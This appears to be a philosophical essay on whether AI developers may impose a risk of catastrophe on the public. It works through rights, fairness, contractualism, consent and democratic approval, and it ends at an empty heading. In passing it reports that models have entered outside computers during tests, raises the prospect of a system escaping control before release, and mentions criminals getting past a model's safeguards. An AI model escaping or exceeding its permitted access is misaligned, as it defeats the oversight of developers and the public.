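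Two other philosophers, David McCarthy and Michael Zimmerman, avoid a threshold by letting the right weaken as the probability falls. A right against a 1% chance of death is then a hundredth as strong as a right against certain death. The right against the risk from a neighbour's cooking is so weak that the neighbour's need for dinner overrides it. In *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research plan, the philosopher Hecht objects that this formula ignores people's own attitudes to risk, and would give a stronger right to someone who cares more about avoiding the danger. A developer can't adapt to cautious people the way a surgeon can, because the risk of extinction it imposes is the same for everyone.

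A further problem, which Dennis McKerlie noticed, is that if only individual rights count, it seems best to spread a danger so thinly that nobody faces a risk large enough to complain about. The extreme case is a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each of eight billion people has a very weak right against it, and a theory that never combines those rights cannot account for the size of the catastrophe.

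Martin Smith's *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes how probable an event is from how normal it is, which roughly means how little special explanation it would need. We look for a special explanation, such as a burst tyre, when a careful driver kills someone, but not when a drunk driver does. Experts disagree about which case AI resembles. Some expect a system far more capable than people to escape human control unless its makers prevent it, while others think such an escape would require a very unusual chain of failures.

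Steigleder compares a general ban on a kind of risk with general permission for it. If a ban would restrict people's freedom too much, they may take the risk. If permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being, anyone taking the risk needs sufficient reasons. Cooking clearly belongs in the first group because a ban would restrict every household. A ban on training frontier models would restrict a few companies directly, though many people would lose the benefits. So developers need to give reasons that are good enough for the people they endanger, and can't just point out that ordinary life is risky too.

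### A fair system of risk-taking

In Hansson's view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right can be overridden. He tries to identify the conditions that would justify overriding it.

Imposing a risk can be unacceptable even when the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory that only one repairman can fix. Sending him in would give him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas outdoors instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or 10 expected deaths. Minimising expected deaths would require the manager to send the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that adding up benefits and harms also does not distinguish between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same gain.

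Hansson therefore builds up a rule in five steps, each of which repairs a fault in the one before.

| People may expose someone to a risk only if | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | A factory's neighbours could fall ill so that people elsewhere grow rich |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | It would stop traffic, since other people's driving rarely benefits a given pedestrian |
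| it meets the condition above, or several people share the same risk under a system whose benefits to that person outweigh it | People could not exchange different risks |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class could live in safety while another does all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
| that system is also fair | This is Hansson's proposal |

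The fourth rule covers cases such as two factories that make different products. Someone who lives near the first may buy only what the second makes, while a neighbour of the second buys only from the first. Each runs a risk for the other's benefit, and both may be better off. The fifth rule adds that each person must get a fair share of the advantages. In Hansson's words, a risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". A company that wants to expose a woman called Ms Smith to a risk must therefore justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is worth taking overall.

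Frontier AI is hard to justify to the farmer from the opening section, who lives where hardly anyone uses it. Drivers endanger one another, but the farmer doesn't expose AI developers to any similar risk. A developer could answer that Hansson lets people exchange different risks, and that the farmer already benefits from a society where inventors take chances, because this led to vaccines and better crops.

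Oberdiek uses a similar argument about Amish farmers, who reject modern transport. They still benefit from a general practice of allowing activities with similar risks and benefits, so they could not reasonably object to cars. Simons finds this promising but worries that it lets one person's gains offset another's risks. The argument works poorly for AI, because vaccines and tractors never carried a several per cent chance of killing everyone, so the farmers have not benefited from a practice of allowing such risks.

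Another difficulty is deciding how much to count as one system. If modern technology has added 20 years to the farmer's life expectancy and an AI launch would take away one, the farmer is still 19 years better off. If all of that technology counts as one system, almost any new danger would pass the test, however little the farmer gained from it. The rule protects people only if each avoidable new risk also has to benefit them.

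The farmer might gain from AI through cheaper medicine or better weather forecasts. But nothing yet guarantees the farmer a share of the gains, let alone a fair one, and a chance of benefiting is a weak justification for exposing someone to the full danger. The farmer also has no say in the decision. Hansson's rule doesn't explicitly require one, but his later procedure for ethical risk analysis examines who decides as well as who benefits. A say matters partly because somebody must judge whether the arrangement is good for the farmer, and a developer in San Francisco is badly placed to judge that.

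So frontier AI currently fails Hansson's test for the farmer, though it might pass for a programmer who uses it every day. It has to pass for both, because the right belongs to each person. This strictness is also a weakness, since a hermit who wanted nothing from society could apparently block any factory whose smoke reached the hut. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail.

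### Complaints before and after the event

Under contractualism, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. On this view, the hermit could not reasonably reject a principle that permits a little smoke if forbidding all smoke would burden other people far more than the smoke burdens the hermit.

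Contractualists hold that people can object only on their own behalf, and they compare these complaints one at a time. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives the example of an unconscious man on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make the passengers late. However many passengers there are, their complaints about being late never add up to the man's complaint about dying.

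Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick and Aaron James, measure it by each person's prospects before the event. Ex post contractualists measure it by the positions people may end up in, such as "the person who dies", regardless of who will occupy them.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference using a case from Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. In the table, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0.

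| Vaccine | What happens | Largest expected loss for any child | Worst outcome for any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 2 | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 0.01 | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whom doctors can identify, die and the rest are unharmed | 10 | Death |

Under the ex ante version, the doctors should choose Vaccine 2, because it leaves no child's prospects much worse than full health. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for its child on the evidence they had. A parent thinking only of their own child would make the same choice. Under the ex post version, the doctors should choose Vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint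 about a paralysed leg.

The ex post version can be far too strict. Air crashes will eventually kill some people on the ground, and any one victim's complaint would outweigh each passenger's interest in a quicker journey. Scanlon once favoured this version but later changed his mind, partly because of Frick's work.

The ex ante version also has unpleasant results. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes. Someone must choose whether he shoots at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 stronger boxes, leaving each person inside with a mild but permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement is 9.5 and escaping unharmed is 10, each hostage's prospects are worth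 about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante version then lets someone die to spare 25 people a minor injury, only because nobody knows who will die.

Frick accepts that the theory sometimes needs supplementing. It implies that we should rescue one trapped miner rather than cut the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, because no future miner has as strong a claim as the trapped one. With 1,000 future miners, choosing the rescue would mean 20 more expected deaths, and Frick agrees that this is too many to justify it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise concludes that the ex ante version may not provide a complete ethics of risk, though it identifies considerations that any such ethics must include.

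### When everyone would die together

The two versions disagree about the vaccine because any given child has a 0.1% chance of dying, while the chance that some child dies is almost 100%. With a shared risk of extinction, these two chances are equal because either everyone dies or no one does.

Curran develops this point with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. That would save 50 lives in expectation, so funding the research would do more good on average.

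The 100 million citizens face a single catastrophe that would kill all of them or none, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 people. The ex post version must therefore discount each citizen's complaint by the five-in-ten-million difference that the research makes. Curran concludes that Arthur should treat the ten patients under both versions. If each citizen's risk were independent, the ex post version would favour the research, because Arthur could expect it to save about 50 people.

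Some contractualists let weaker complaints add up if they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. Curran tests whether a complaint is serious enough by asking whether someone may refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road and would run a tiny risk of being hit if he crossed to help. He has to cross, so his complaint about that risk is too weak to count against the child's, and the citizens' complaints are too weak for the same reason.

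AI developers might use this argument, because people are dying now of diseases that AI could help cure, and their claims may seem far stronger than anyone's claim against a small risk of catastrophe. But the patients in Curran's case will almost certainly survive if Arthur pays, whereas nobody knows which patients a new AI system would save. A developer would also be creating a danger, while Arthur would only be failing to remove one.

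The size of the risk matters too. A 3% chance of extinction is 60,000 times the difference that Arthur's research would make. If crossing the road carried a 3% chance of death, many people would think Harry could reasonably refuse. Complaints about a risk that large are probably serious enough to add together. If so, the dispute over AI has little in common with the late trains example, because each person's complaint is about their own death, which nobody can dismiss as trivial.

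A strict contractualist who never adds complaints together still faces McKerlie's problem, because the strongest complaint against a 3% risk is the same whether the system endangers one person or eight billion. This view also leaves out the loss of humanity's future, since people who never exist have no complaint. It can explain why a developer owes each person a justification, but not why extinction would be so much worse than a single death.

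The ex ante and ex post versions differ again on an AI disaster that kills only some people. If an engineered pandemic were certain to kill one person in 1,000, each person's prospects would be like those under Vaccine 2, and the objection would again be stronger under the ex post version than under the ex ante one.

### A woman of 75 and a boy of 10

Bostrom's model showed that old people can prefer an earlier launch than young people, even when a catastrophe would kill everyone at once. Suppose a 75-year-old woman can expect to live 12 more years and a 10-year-old boy can expect to live 75 more. If developers launch a powerful AI system now, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone. If everyone survives, the system's medicine will give each person another 20 years. If developers instead wait 20 years, the risk will fall to 1%. The woman would be dead by then, but the boy would be 30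 and could still get the same medicine.

| | Expected years if they launch now | Expected years if they wait | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 75 | 28.8 | 12 | Launching now, by 16.8 years |
| Boy of 10 | 85.5 | 94.3 | Waiting, by 8.8 years |

The ex ante version favours launching because the woman has the stronger complaint. She would lose more from waiting than the boy would from a launch. Bostrom takes much the same view of the risk in his case for an early launch. But the result depends on the figures. If the risk today were above about 16%, the boy would have the stronger complaint. If the medicine had only an even chance of working, each would lose about eight years, so their complaints would be almost equal.

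An ex post version that ignored probabilities would favour waiting. In the worst outcome of launching now, the boy dies at 10 and loses 95 years, while the woman loses 20 from waiting. But this version would also forbid the later launch, since even a 1% risk means a child could die. It would forbid a one-in-a-billion risk for the same reason, which brings back the problem of paralysis.

Rüger and Curran both think the ex post version should discount each loss by its probability. The boy has a 10% chance of losing 95 years, so his loss counts as 9.5 years. The woman has a 90% chance of missing out on the medicine and losing 20 years, so hers counts as 18. Her loss is now the larger one, so the ex post version favours launching, as the ex ante version does.

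Contractualists could still side with the boy. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, and the developers might kill the boy if they launch, whereas if they wait, they would fail to save the woman from dying of old age. If this difference made the boy's complaint count double, it would narrowly outweigh the woman's, by 17.5 years to 16.8. Those who let serious complaints add up could also side with the boy because children under 15 outnumber people over 65 by more than two to one, although a full count would have to include everyone in between.

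Hansson's rule seems to favour the boy too, since launching now is worse for him than waiting. Never launching is the wrong comparison for him because he could wait. A developer who used it could say that an early launch works to the boy's advantage, since he could expect 85.5 years with the launch and 75 if nobody ever built the system. The woman may think a 10% risk well worth taking for herself, but the developers can't give her that gamble without imposing it on the boy.

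## Could consent license the risk?

If everyone exposed to the risk from AI freely agreed to it, including the 75-year-old woman and the 10-year-old boy, most objections would disappear. *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (MacLean, 2012) gives examples of how much consent can change, such as the difference between employment and servitude, or between life-saving surgery and assault with a deadly weapon.

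### What valid consent requires

To give informed consent, a person must have the relevant information, understand it, choose voluntarily and be free to refuse. A patient who signs a form in a language they can't read has not understood the risk. A prisoner who joins a dangerous drug trial in return for early release may understand the risk, but is probably under too much pressure to choose freely. A surgeon who would operate whatever the patient said is not really asking for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that requiring consent gives a single patient a veto over some treatments, even against the will of many expert doctors.

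The first condition, that people be informed, is hard to meet for frontier AI, but it can be met. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that the information a rational person would need is sometimes unavailable for a new technology, whereas doctors usually know at least what a treatment might do. But the first volunteers to take a new drug also face unknown dangers, and they can consent if researchers are honest about what nobody knows. Someone could likewise accept the risk from AI after learning how widely experts disagree about it, so informing people is a smaller obstacle than ensuring they are free to refuse.

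### A veto for eight billion people

In 2006 Hansson set out a dilemma for anyone who wants to extend informed consent from medicine to large projects. If every affected person can veto a project, almost no large project can go ahead. If each of 1,000 people living near a proposed railway has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 23,000. With eight billion people, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 1 in 3,000. But if the builders can overrule people who refuse, they have not obtained informed consent, because their rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (Hansson, quoted by Häggström).

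An individual veto works in medicine because most medical risks fall on one person. A patient who refuses an operation does not stop the surgeon from operating on someone else. But anyone who vetoed an AI launch would also be deciding for others, including people who hoped to live longer because of it.

Hansson also objected that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, and that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan when they should have helped to shape it. Someone who could only say yes or no to superintelligence could not ask for a slower launch, or for a narrower system for medical research only.

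The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed a way to avoid the veto. Developers would publish the relevant information widely and in understandable form, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may still be too strict, and he doubts that approval by a majority would be informed consent at all.

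The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends a collective version of informed consent. Varelius thinks that a veto is sometimes appropriate, but that otherwise each person's power over a group decision should depend on how much they have at stake. For example, a landowner should not be able to veto the use of a field that means nothing to them if other people need it to survive. Weighting power by stakes would stop an investor's hope of profit from counting as much as a bystander's life. It helps less when lives are at stake on both sides, as they are for the woman and the boy. It also doesn't restore the right to opt out, since people with a great deal at stake could still lose.

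Häggström thinks geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is perhaps the closest parallel to deploying superhuman AI. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers proposals such as spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of the effects, scientists could not predict all of them, and some would fall on people not yet born. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, researchers should therefore notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, obtain their informed consent. Wong thinks getting it from everyone is practically impossible, and argues that those who insist on it rely on a particular ideal of democracy, in which the people affected take part directly in decisions.

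Some of the writers Wong discusses also think geoengineering research needs justifying before anyone deploys the technology, because research creates vested interests and momentum. The case for seeking consent early is stronger with AI, since models have already entered outside organisations' computers during tests. If a system could escape before its release, it would be too late for a company to ask for consent at release.

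*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that the need for consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. An AI developer might argue the same about AI, because it might save people who are dying now. Emergencies sometimes justify acting without consent, as when firefighters demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading. But firefighters have public authority to do this, and we would be much more suspicious if a property developer declared the emergency, demolished the house and then built on the land.

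### Does using AI mean agreeing to its risks?

AI companies could argue that people have already agreed to the risks by using their products. Philosophers call agreement shown through conduct tacit consent. When a train passenger asks whether anyone minds an open window and nobody answers, the silence counts as consent. It would not count if it came from a passenger who was asleep, or from one who could escape the draught only by jumping off the train. The philosopher David Hume used a similar example against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not leap into the sea.

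So tacit consent requires that people know how others will interpret their conduct and can refuse without unreasonable hardship. The table compares three people.

| Person | What they probably know about the danger | What refusing AI would cost them | How much safer it would make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who uses AI every day | Something, from the news | Slower work, or perhaps the job | Hardly at all |
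| A farmer who has heard of AI but doesn't use it | A little | Any future benefits from using it | Not at all |
| A village child who has never heard of AI | Nothing | The child can't refuse something unknown | Not at all |

The programmer has come closest to consenting. Hansson allows that informed consent may apply to a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. But the programmer can't accept a risk on behalf of the farmer or the child.

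Suppose a company added a clear warning about human extinction to its terms of service, and the programmer clicked "agree". The programmer would then be informed, but would face the risk with or without the chatbot, so the click would show only a preference for having the chatbot.

If using AI counts as agreeing to the risk, then not using it should count as refusing, and the argument backfires because most of the world's people do not use the leading systems each week. Many of them lack a computer or a reliable internet connection, so we can infer little about what they think of the danger from their not using AI, and we can infer little about the programmer's view from the programmer's use of it.

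A more indirect version of the argument, like Starr's method, infers consent from other risks people take, such as driving. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of whether two technologies are equally risky, and assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across parts of life. A parent may accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying on the road but refuse the same chance that the whole family dies together. Wong adds that the method gives power to the experts who claim to know the measure, because they could infer the public's consent without asking anyone.

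### What rational people would agree to

*Risk and Consent* (MacLean, 1982) argues that the consent of the people affected is the most promising justification for a risk imposed by a central authority. Since nobody can obtain actual consent from so many people, MacLean turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. Models of consent that depend less on real agreement can justify more decisions, but they are more controversial.

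Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim who would almost certainly want to live. They can't ask, waiting could be fatal, and the patient will receive the benefit as well as the risk. If the patient wakes up and refuses, the doctors must stop, even if any rational person would have agreed. Unlike the unconscious patient, most adults exposed to AI risk could be asked whether they consent.

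The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If someone would have sold a painting for $1,000 last week, that does not entitle a buyer to take it today and leave $1,000. Wong adds that if a decision is legitimate because it is fair or reasonable, imagined consent adds nothing to its justification.

It is also hard to say what rational people would agree to. The American philosopher John Rawls suggested choosing principles for society as if we did not know our own place in it. Suppose someone who wants the most years of life has an even chance of being the woman of 75 or the boy of 10. On the earlier figures, launching now offers about 57 expected years and waiting 20 years offers about 53, so they would launch. But there are more than twice as many children under 15 as people over 65. If the chance of being the boy is two in three, launching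 offers 66.6 years and waiting offers 66.9, so they would wait. Someone who disliked gambling with their life might wait in both cases.

Wong thinks the disagreement is deeper for geoengineering, because reasonable people have incompatible ideas of a good life and a good society. The same is true of AI, where one person may think a world in which machines do all the work is a paradise, while another thinks it would take away what makes life worthwhile, and calling one of them irrational would not mean they had consented.

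Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling out a risk than for licensing one. If no reasonable person in the farmer's position would accept a gamble, a developer can't justify it to the farmer. But the farmer hasn't necessarily accepted a gamble just because some reasonable people would.

*Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (MacLean, 1986) examines how regulatory agencies can appeal to the consent of the governed when they decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislatures set up most of these agencies and gave them limited authority. An AI company lacks even this indirect link to the public, so it has less right than an agency to assume that the public would agree.

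### What wages for dangerous work show

Market prices might be better evidence of consent than subscriptions or imagined agreements. Adam Smith argued that unpleasant or dangerous jobs must pay more to attract workers, and economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. A miner who knows the danger and takes the job for the higher wage seems to have consented to the risk at that price.

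Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues in *Risk and Rationality* that the people best able to give free and informed consent to dangerous work usually refuse it, because they are well educated and have other ways to earn a living. Those who accept it are often poor or badly informed, so their consent is doubtful. In Appalachia, a mining region of the eastern United States, companies based elsewhere controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights and the only jobs, so miners could take a dangerous job, go without work or leave home.

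Shrader-Frechette (2001) argues in *Workplace Pollution* that higher pay and information about the risks are not enough to avoid exploiting workers who have no good alternative, and that employers often withhold the information anyway. She is responding to some economists who say that employers can avoid exploitation by telling workers about the risks. At the Mound nuclear facility in Ohio, a government contractor left workers' test samples unanalysed between 1991 and 1994. When it analysed them, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, a radioactive substance. The contractor then kept the results from the Department of Energy for another nine months.

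Ignorance also distorts the prices that economists infer from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. An economist would calculate that the workers value preventing one death at $10 million. But if the workers believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, they were asking for $100 million per expected death. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* criticises such calculations for assuming that workers get accurate information from employers who have an incentive to conceal it. If the value of a statistical life used to weigh AI's benefits comes from workers who underestimated their danger, it may therefore be too low.

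Hazard pay may still exist despite these criticisms. A reader in the discussion of *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) distinguishes the idea of such pay from attempts to measure it, and argues that the riskier of two otherwise similar jobs will generally pay more. Consent can also be valid without good alternatives, as when a cancer patient who must choose between surgery and death agrees to surgery. But the surgeon did not cause the cancer, whereas the companies that offered Appalachian miners dangerous jobs also controlled their alternatives.

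Some ethicists think informed consent is enough to make dangerous work acceptable, while others also require fair hazard pay (Hughes, 2018, *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*). AI developers do not meet even the more permissive standard. A miner has taken a job, receives a wage and can resign, but the farmer has no contract with an AI company and cannot opt out of the risk. The practice of paying workers to take risks therefore does not show that the farmer has consented to the risk from AI.

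### Deployment as an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, whether or not anybody intends it as research. Frontier AI fits this description well, unlike a bridge of a familiar design, whose behavior engineers can predict from long experience. Häggström notes that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in models for many months after release, so the public is helping to find out what the models can do.

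Experiments on people have strict rules, which suggests that AI releases should have some too. Van de Poel compared three codes for medical and other human research: the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. All three require informed consent. Since a whole society can rarely give informed consent, he derived 16 conditions for introducing a new technology from the principles behind the codes.

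| Principle | Conditions for a new technology | Related rules for research on people |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience | Experiment on people only if other methods won't do; monitor and minimise risks; stop if necessary |
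| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Expect benefits that outweigh the risks; use qualified researchers and sound methods |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those exposed influence over the experiment; let them withdraw | Obtain each person's informed consent; let them withdraw |
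| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it | Select people fairly; protect vulnerable groups; compensate for harm; submit the plan to an ethics committee |

Van de Poel does not require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody can estimate either well enough for an experimental technology. This omission is a serious weakness when the possible harm is extinction. A model with a 3% chance of killing everyone could satisfy the condition on benefits just by being useful. The conditions on containing risk would have to exclude it, but van de Poel allows strong moral reasons to override any of his 16 conditions.

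The right to withdraw also raises Hansson's dilemma again. Someone who dislikes nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand, but nobody can withdraw from a shared risk of extinction unless the experiment stops for everyone. So van de Poel's framework, which was meant to avoid an individual veto, either gives each person a veto in this case or cannot give them a real right to withdraw.

The release of Astra, OpenAI's model with "Critical" cyber capability, is a useful test case. OpenAI does best on avoiding harm. It tested the model, slowed its training programme in August and strengthened the safeguards for release. It can also monitor customers and cut off their access, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. The release has a clear benefit too, since companies can use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals exploit them.

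The release does much worse on autonomy. OpenAI announced what Astra could do, but a patient in a small rural hospital is unlikely to have read the announcement. Neither California's law nor the European Union's requires a democratic body to approve a model before its release. If a criminal got past the safeguards and used Astra to attack the hospital, neither the patient nor the hospital would have had any say in the release or any way to opt out of the risk. The release also raises a problem of justice, because a hospital with old software and no security staff is more exposed than a large bank and less able to use Astra to defend itself. Some of the harm could be irreversible, because even if the hospital restored its records, patients might have died while the computers were down.

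A developer could cite the exceptions to consent in medical research, but those exceptions are narrow. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) lists alternatives for when individual consent is impossible, such as asking a community, giving public notice or seeking a waiver from an independent review board. Under the Common Rule, a board can normally waive consent only if the research poses minimal risk. That means roughly the risks of daily life, which a 3% chance of death far exceeds. The board must also find that the study would be impracticable without the waiver and that the waiver won't harm the participants' rights or welfare.

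American rules allow some dangerous trials without consent, for example on people whose hearts have stopped. The patients' lives must already be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and each patient must have a prospect of benefiting directly. Researchers must also consult the community and inform the public beforehand. These trials are the closest medical parallel to Bostrom's argument that everyone is already dying and superintelligence might save them. But the exception exists because people in cardiac arrest are unable to consent, which isn't true of most people who are ageing.

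The review board matters as much as the rule it applies. It must include someone from outside the institution and someone who is not a scientist, and it can refuse permission. OpenAI's leaders, however, can overrule its safety group, subject to oversight by the company's board. They would therefore be deciding whether their own experiment was safe enough to run without its subjects' consent.

### Children and people not yet born

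About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so even if every adult agreed to the risk, some two billion children would need someone to decide for them. Parents may consent to dangerous surgery for a sick child because the child stands to benefit, but they may not volunteer a healthy child for an equally dangerous stunt, however much the family would earn. Similarly, research rules generally allow a child to face more than a slight risk only if the child may benefit directly.

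A parent who considered only the 10-year-old boy would refuse an immediate launch. The parent might still be tempted to agree for the sake of the boy's grandmother, or because of a job at an AI company. A child with leukaemia might have a strong interest in an earlier launch. Parents could therefore disagree even if each decided honestly on their child's behalf. Parents also have no authority to accept a risk for someone else's child.

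Nobody can ask people who don't yet exist for their consent. Wong gives this as one reason why explicit consent can't settle questions about geoengineering, and Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent of future generations rest on philosophical confusion. If their consent were necessary, nobody could build a city or even have a child. So their lack of consent is not a special objection to AI.

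The fact that future people can't consent doesn't entitle developers to ignore them. If an AI catastrophe left survivors under a permanent dictatorship, people born a century later would have to live with a choice that nobody could have asked them about. A company that buries leaking drums of poison likewise endangers children who are not yet born, and it can't excuse itself by saying that none of them objected.

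## Could a democratic decision stand in for individual consent?

Governments regularly expose people to risks that some of them oppose. A council that raises a speed limit endangers residents who opposed the increase, yet few of them would deny that the council has the authority to set speed limits. If an elected legislature approved the development of superintelligence, it might likewise have the authority to impose the risk on people who objected.

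The argument for this starts with decisions that have to be the same for everyone. A road can't have a different speed limit for each resident, and the world can't both launch superintelligence and not launch it. Since people disagree, some will have to live with a result they opposed. If everyone has a veto, as in Hansson's dilemma, one person can block what everyone else wants, and if a company decides, a few executives choose for everyone. A majority vote between two options gives everyone equal power, and no more than half of the voters can lose. The losers have not consented, but they have a reason to accept the result because their judgement counted as much as anyone else's.

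### What a vote needs

They have that reason only if the vote was a fair way to decide. Voters must have a real choice, including the option to refuse. A ballot that offered only a launch this year or next would not let anyone say no. The vote also has to come before a company builds a system capable of escaping.

Voters also need to know about the benefits, the dangers and who stands to profit, but they don't have to understand how a model works.

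A further condition is that people can reverse the decision. People who lose an election can usually accept it because they can try again, and a council can lower a speed limit that proves too high. But nobody could reverse a decision that caused extinction. This is a good reason to approve AI development in stages and to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions.

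Minorities also need protection. A majority should not be able to put every toxic waste dump beside the same small community just because it can outvote the people there. This is less of a problem with extinction, because the majority would die too. But AI could also cause smaller disasters that mainly harm a minority while the majority keeps most of the benefits. Children can't vote at all. In the earlier example, the 75-year-old woman could vote for an immediate launch, but the 10-year-old boy, who would lose almost nine expected years of life, would have no say.

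### Two votes on nuclear power

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never opened, and parliament soon banned nuclear power. The choice was real because the government obeyed the result, even though the plant was ready to run. But some people may have been voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, rather than the plant. He had hinted that he would resign if the plant lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year.

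Sweden's vote on nuclear power in March 1980 offered less of a choice. All three options on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to vote for. The options differed mainly in how fast the plants would close and who would own them. The most cautious option, closure within ten years, won 38.7% of the vote and narrowly lost to a slower one with 39.1%. Parliament then decided to close all the reactors by 2010. In 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

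Swedes could change their minds about nuclear power because reactors can be shut down or replaced one at a time. If a country voted to release a dangerous model for anyone to download, it could not undo the release once people had copies.

### The kind master

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that people like her can object to the company's power over them as well as to the danger, because the company could expose them to a risk and they had no way to control or contest its decision.

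Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, as Douglas and colleagues do when they write about AI. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices whenever they like and without having to answer for it. The standard example is an enslaved person whose kind master lets them do as they please. The enslaved person is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. They may also have to keep the master happy.

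People can therefore be dominated even when the risk is low and the decision-maker means well. Suppose a company could show that its next model had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its chief executive was extremely careful. The farmer who hardly benefits from AI would still depend on the company's goodwill, because the next chief executive might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance. Anthropic may have had good reasons to drop its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, but nobody exposed to those risks could have stopped it.

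This account also faces a version of the problem of paralysis, since people who drive or throw a frisbee in a park endanger strangers without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees and that other considerations, such as the social benefits of driving, can outweigh it. This is plausible, but AI developers could then answer that the benefits of AI outweigh it too. The theory also barely applies to the ten-year-old boy, because it concerns relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a child may be wrong for other reasons.

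As remedies, Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people a role in decisions about the risks they face, ways to contest those decisions, and institutions that check whoever makes them. Some checks would constrain AI companies much more than others. Published risk reports and outside reviewers without a veto leave a company free to do what it likes. A court that can punish the company afterwards ends its impunity for smaller disasters, but would be no use after human extinction. So the essential check is a public body that can refuse permission beforehand and must answer to courts and voters for its decisions.

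That body would also need limits, because a majority with unchecked power can dominate a minority just as a company can. Even if these checks ended domination, the risk could still be large, because voters might knowingly approve a reckless launch. Someone who voted against it could still object that the danger was too great.

### What the public has said

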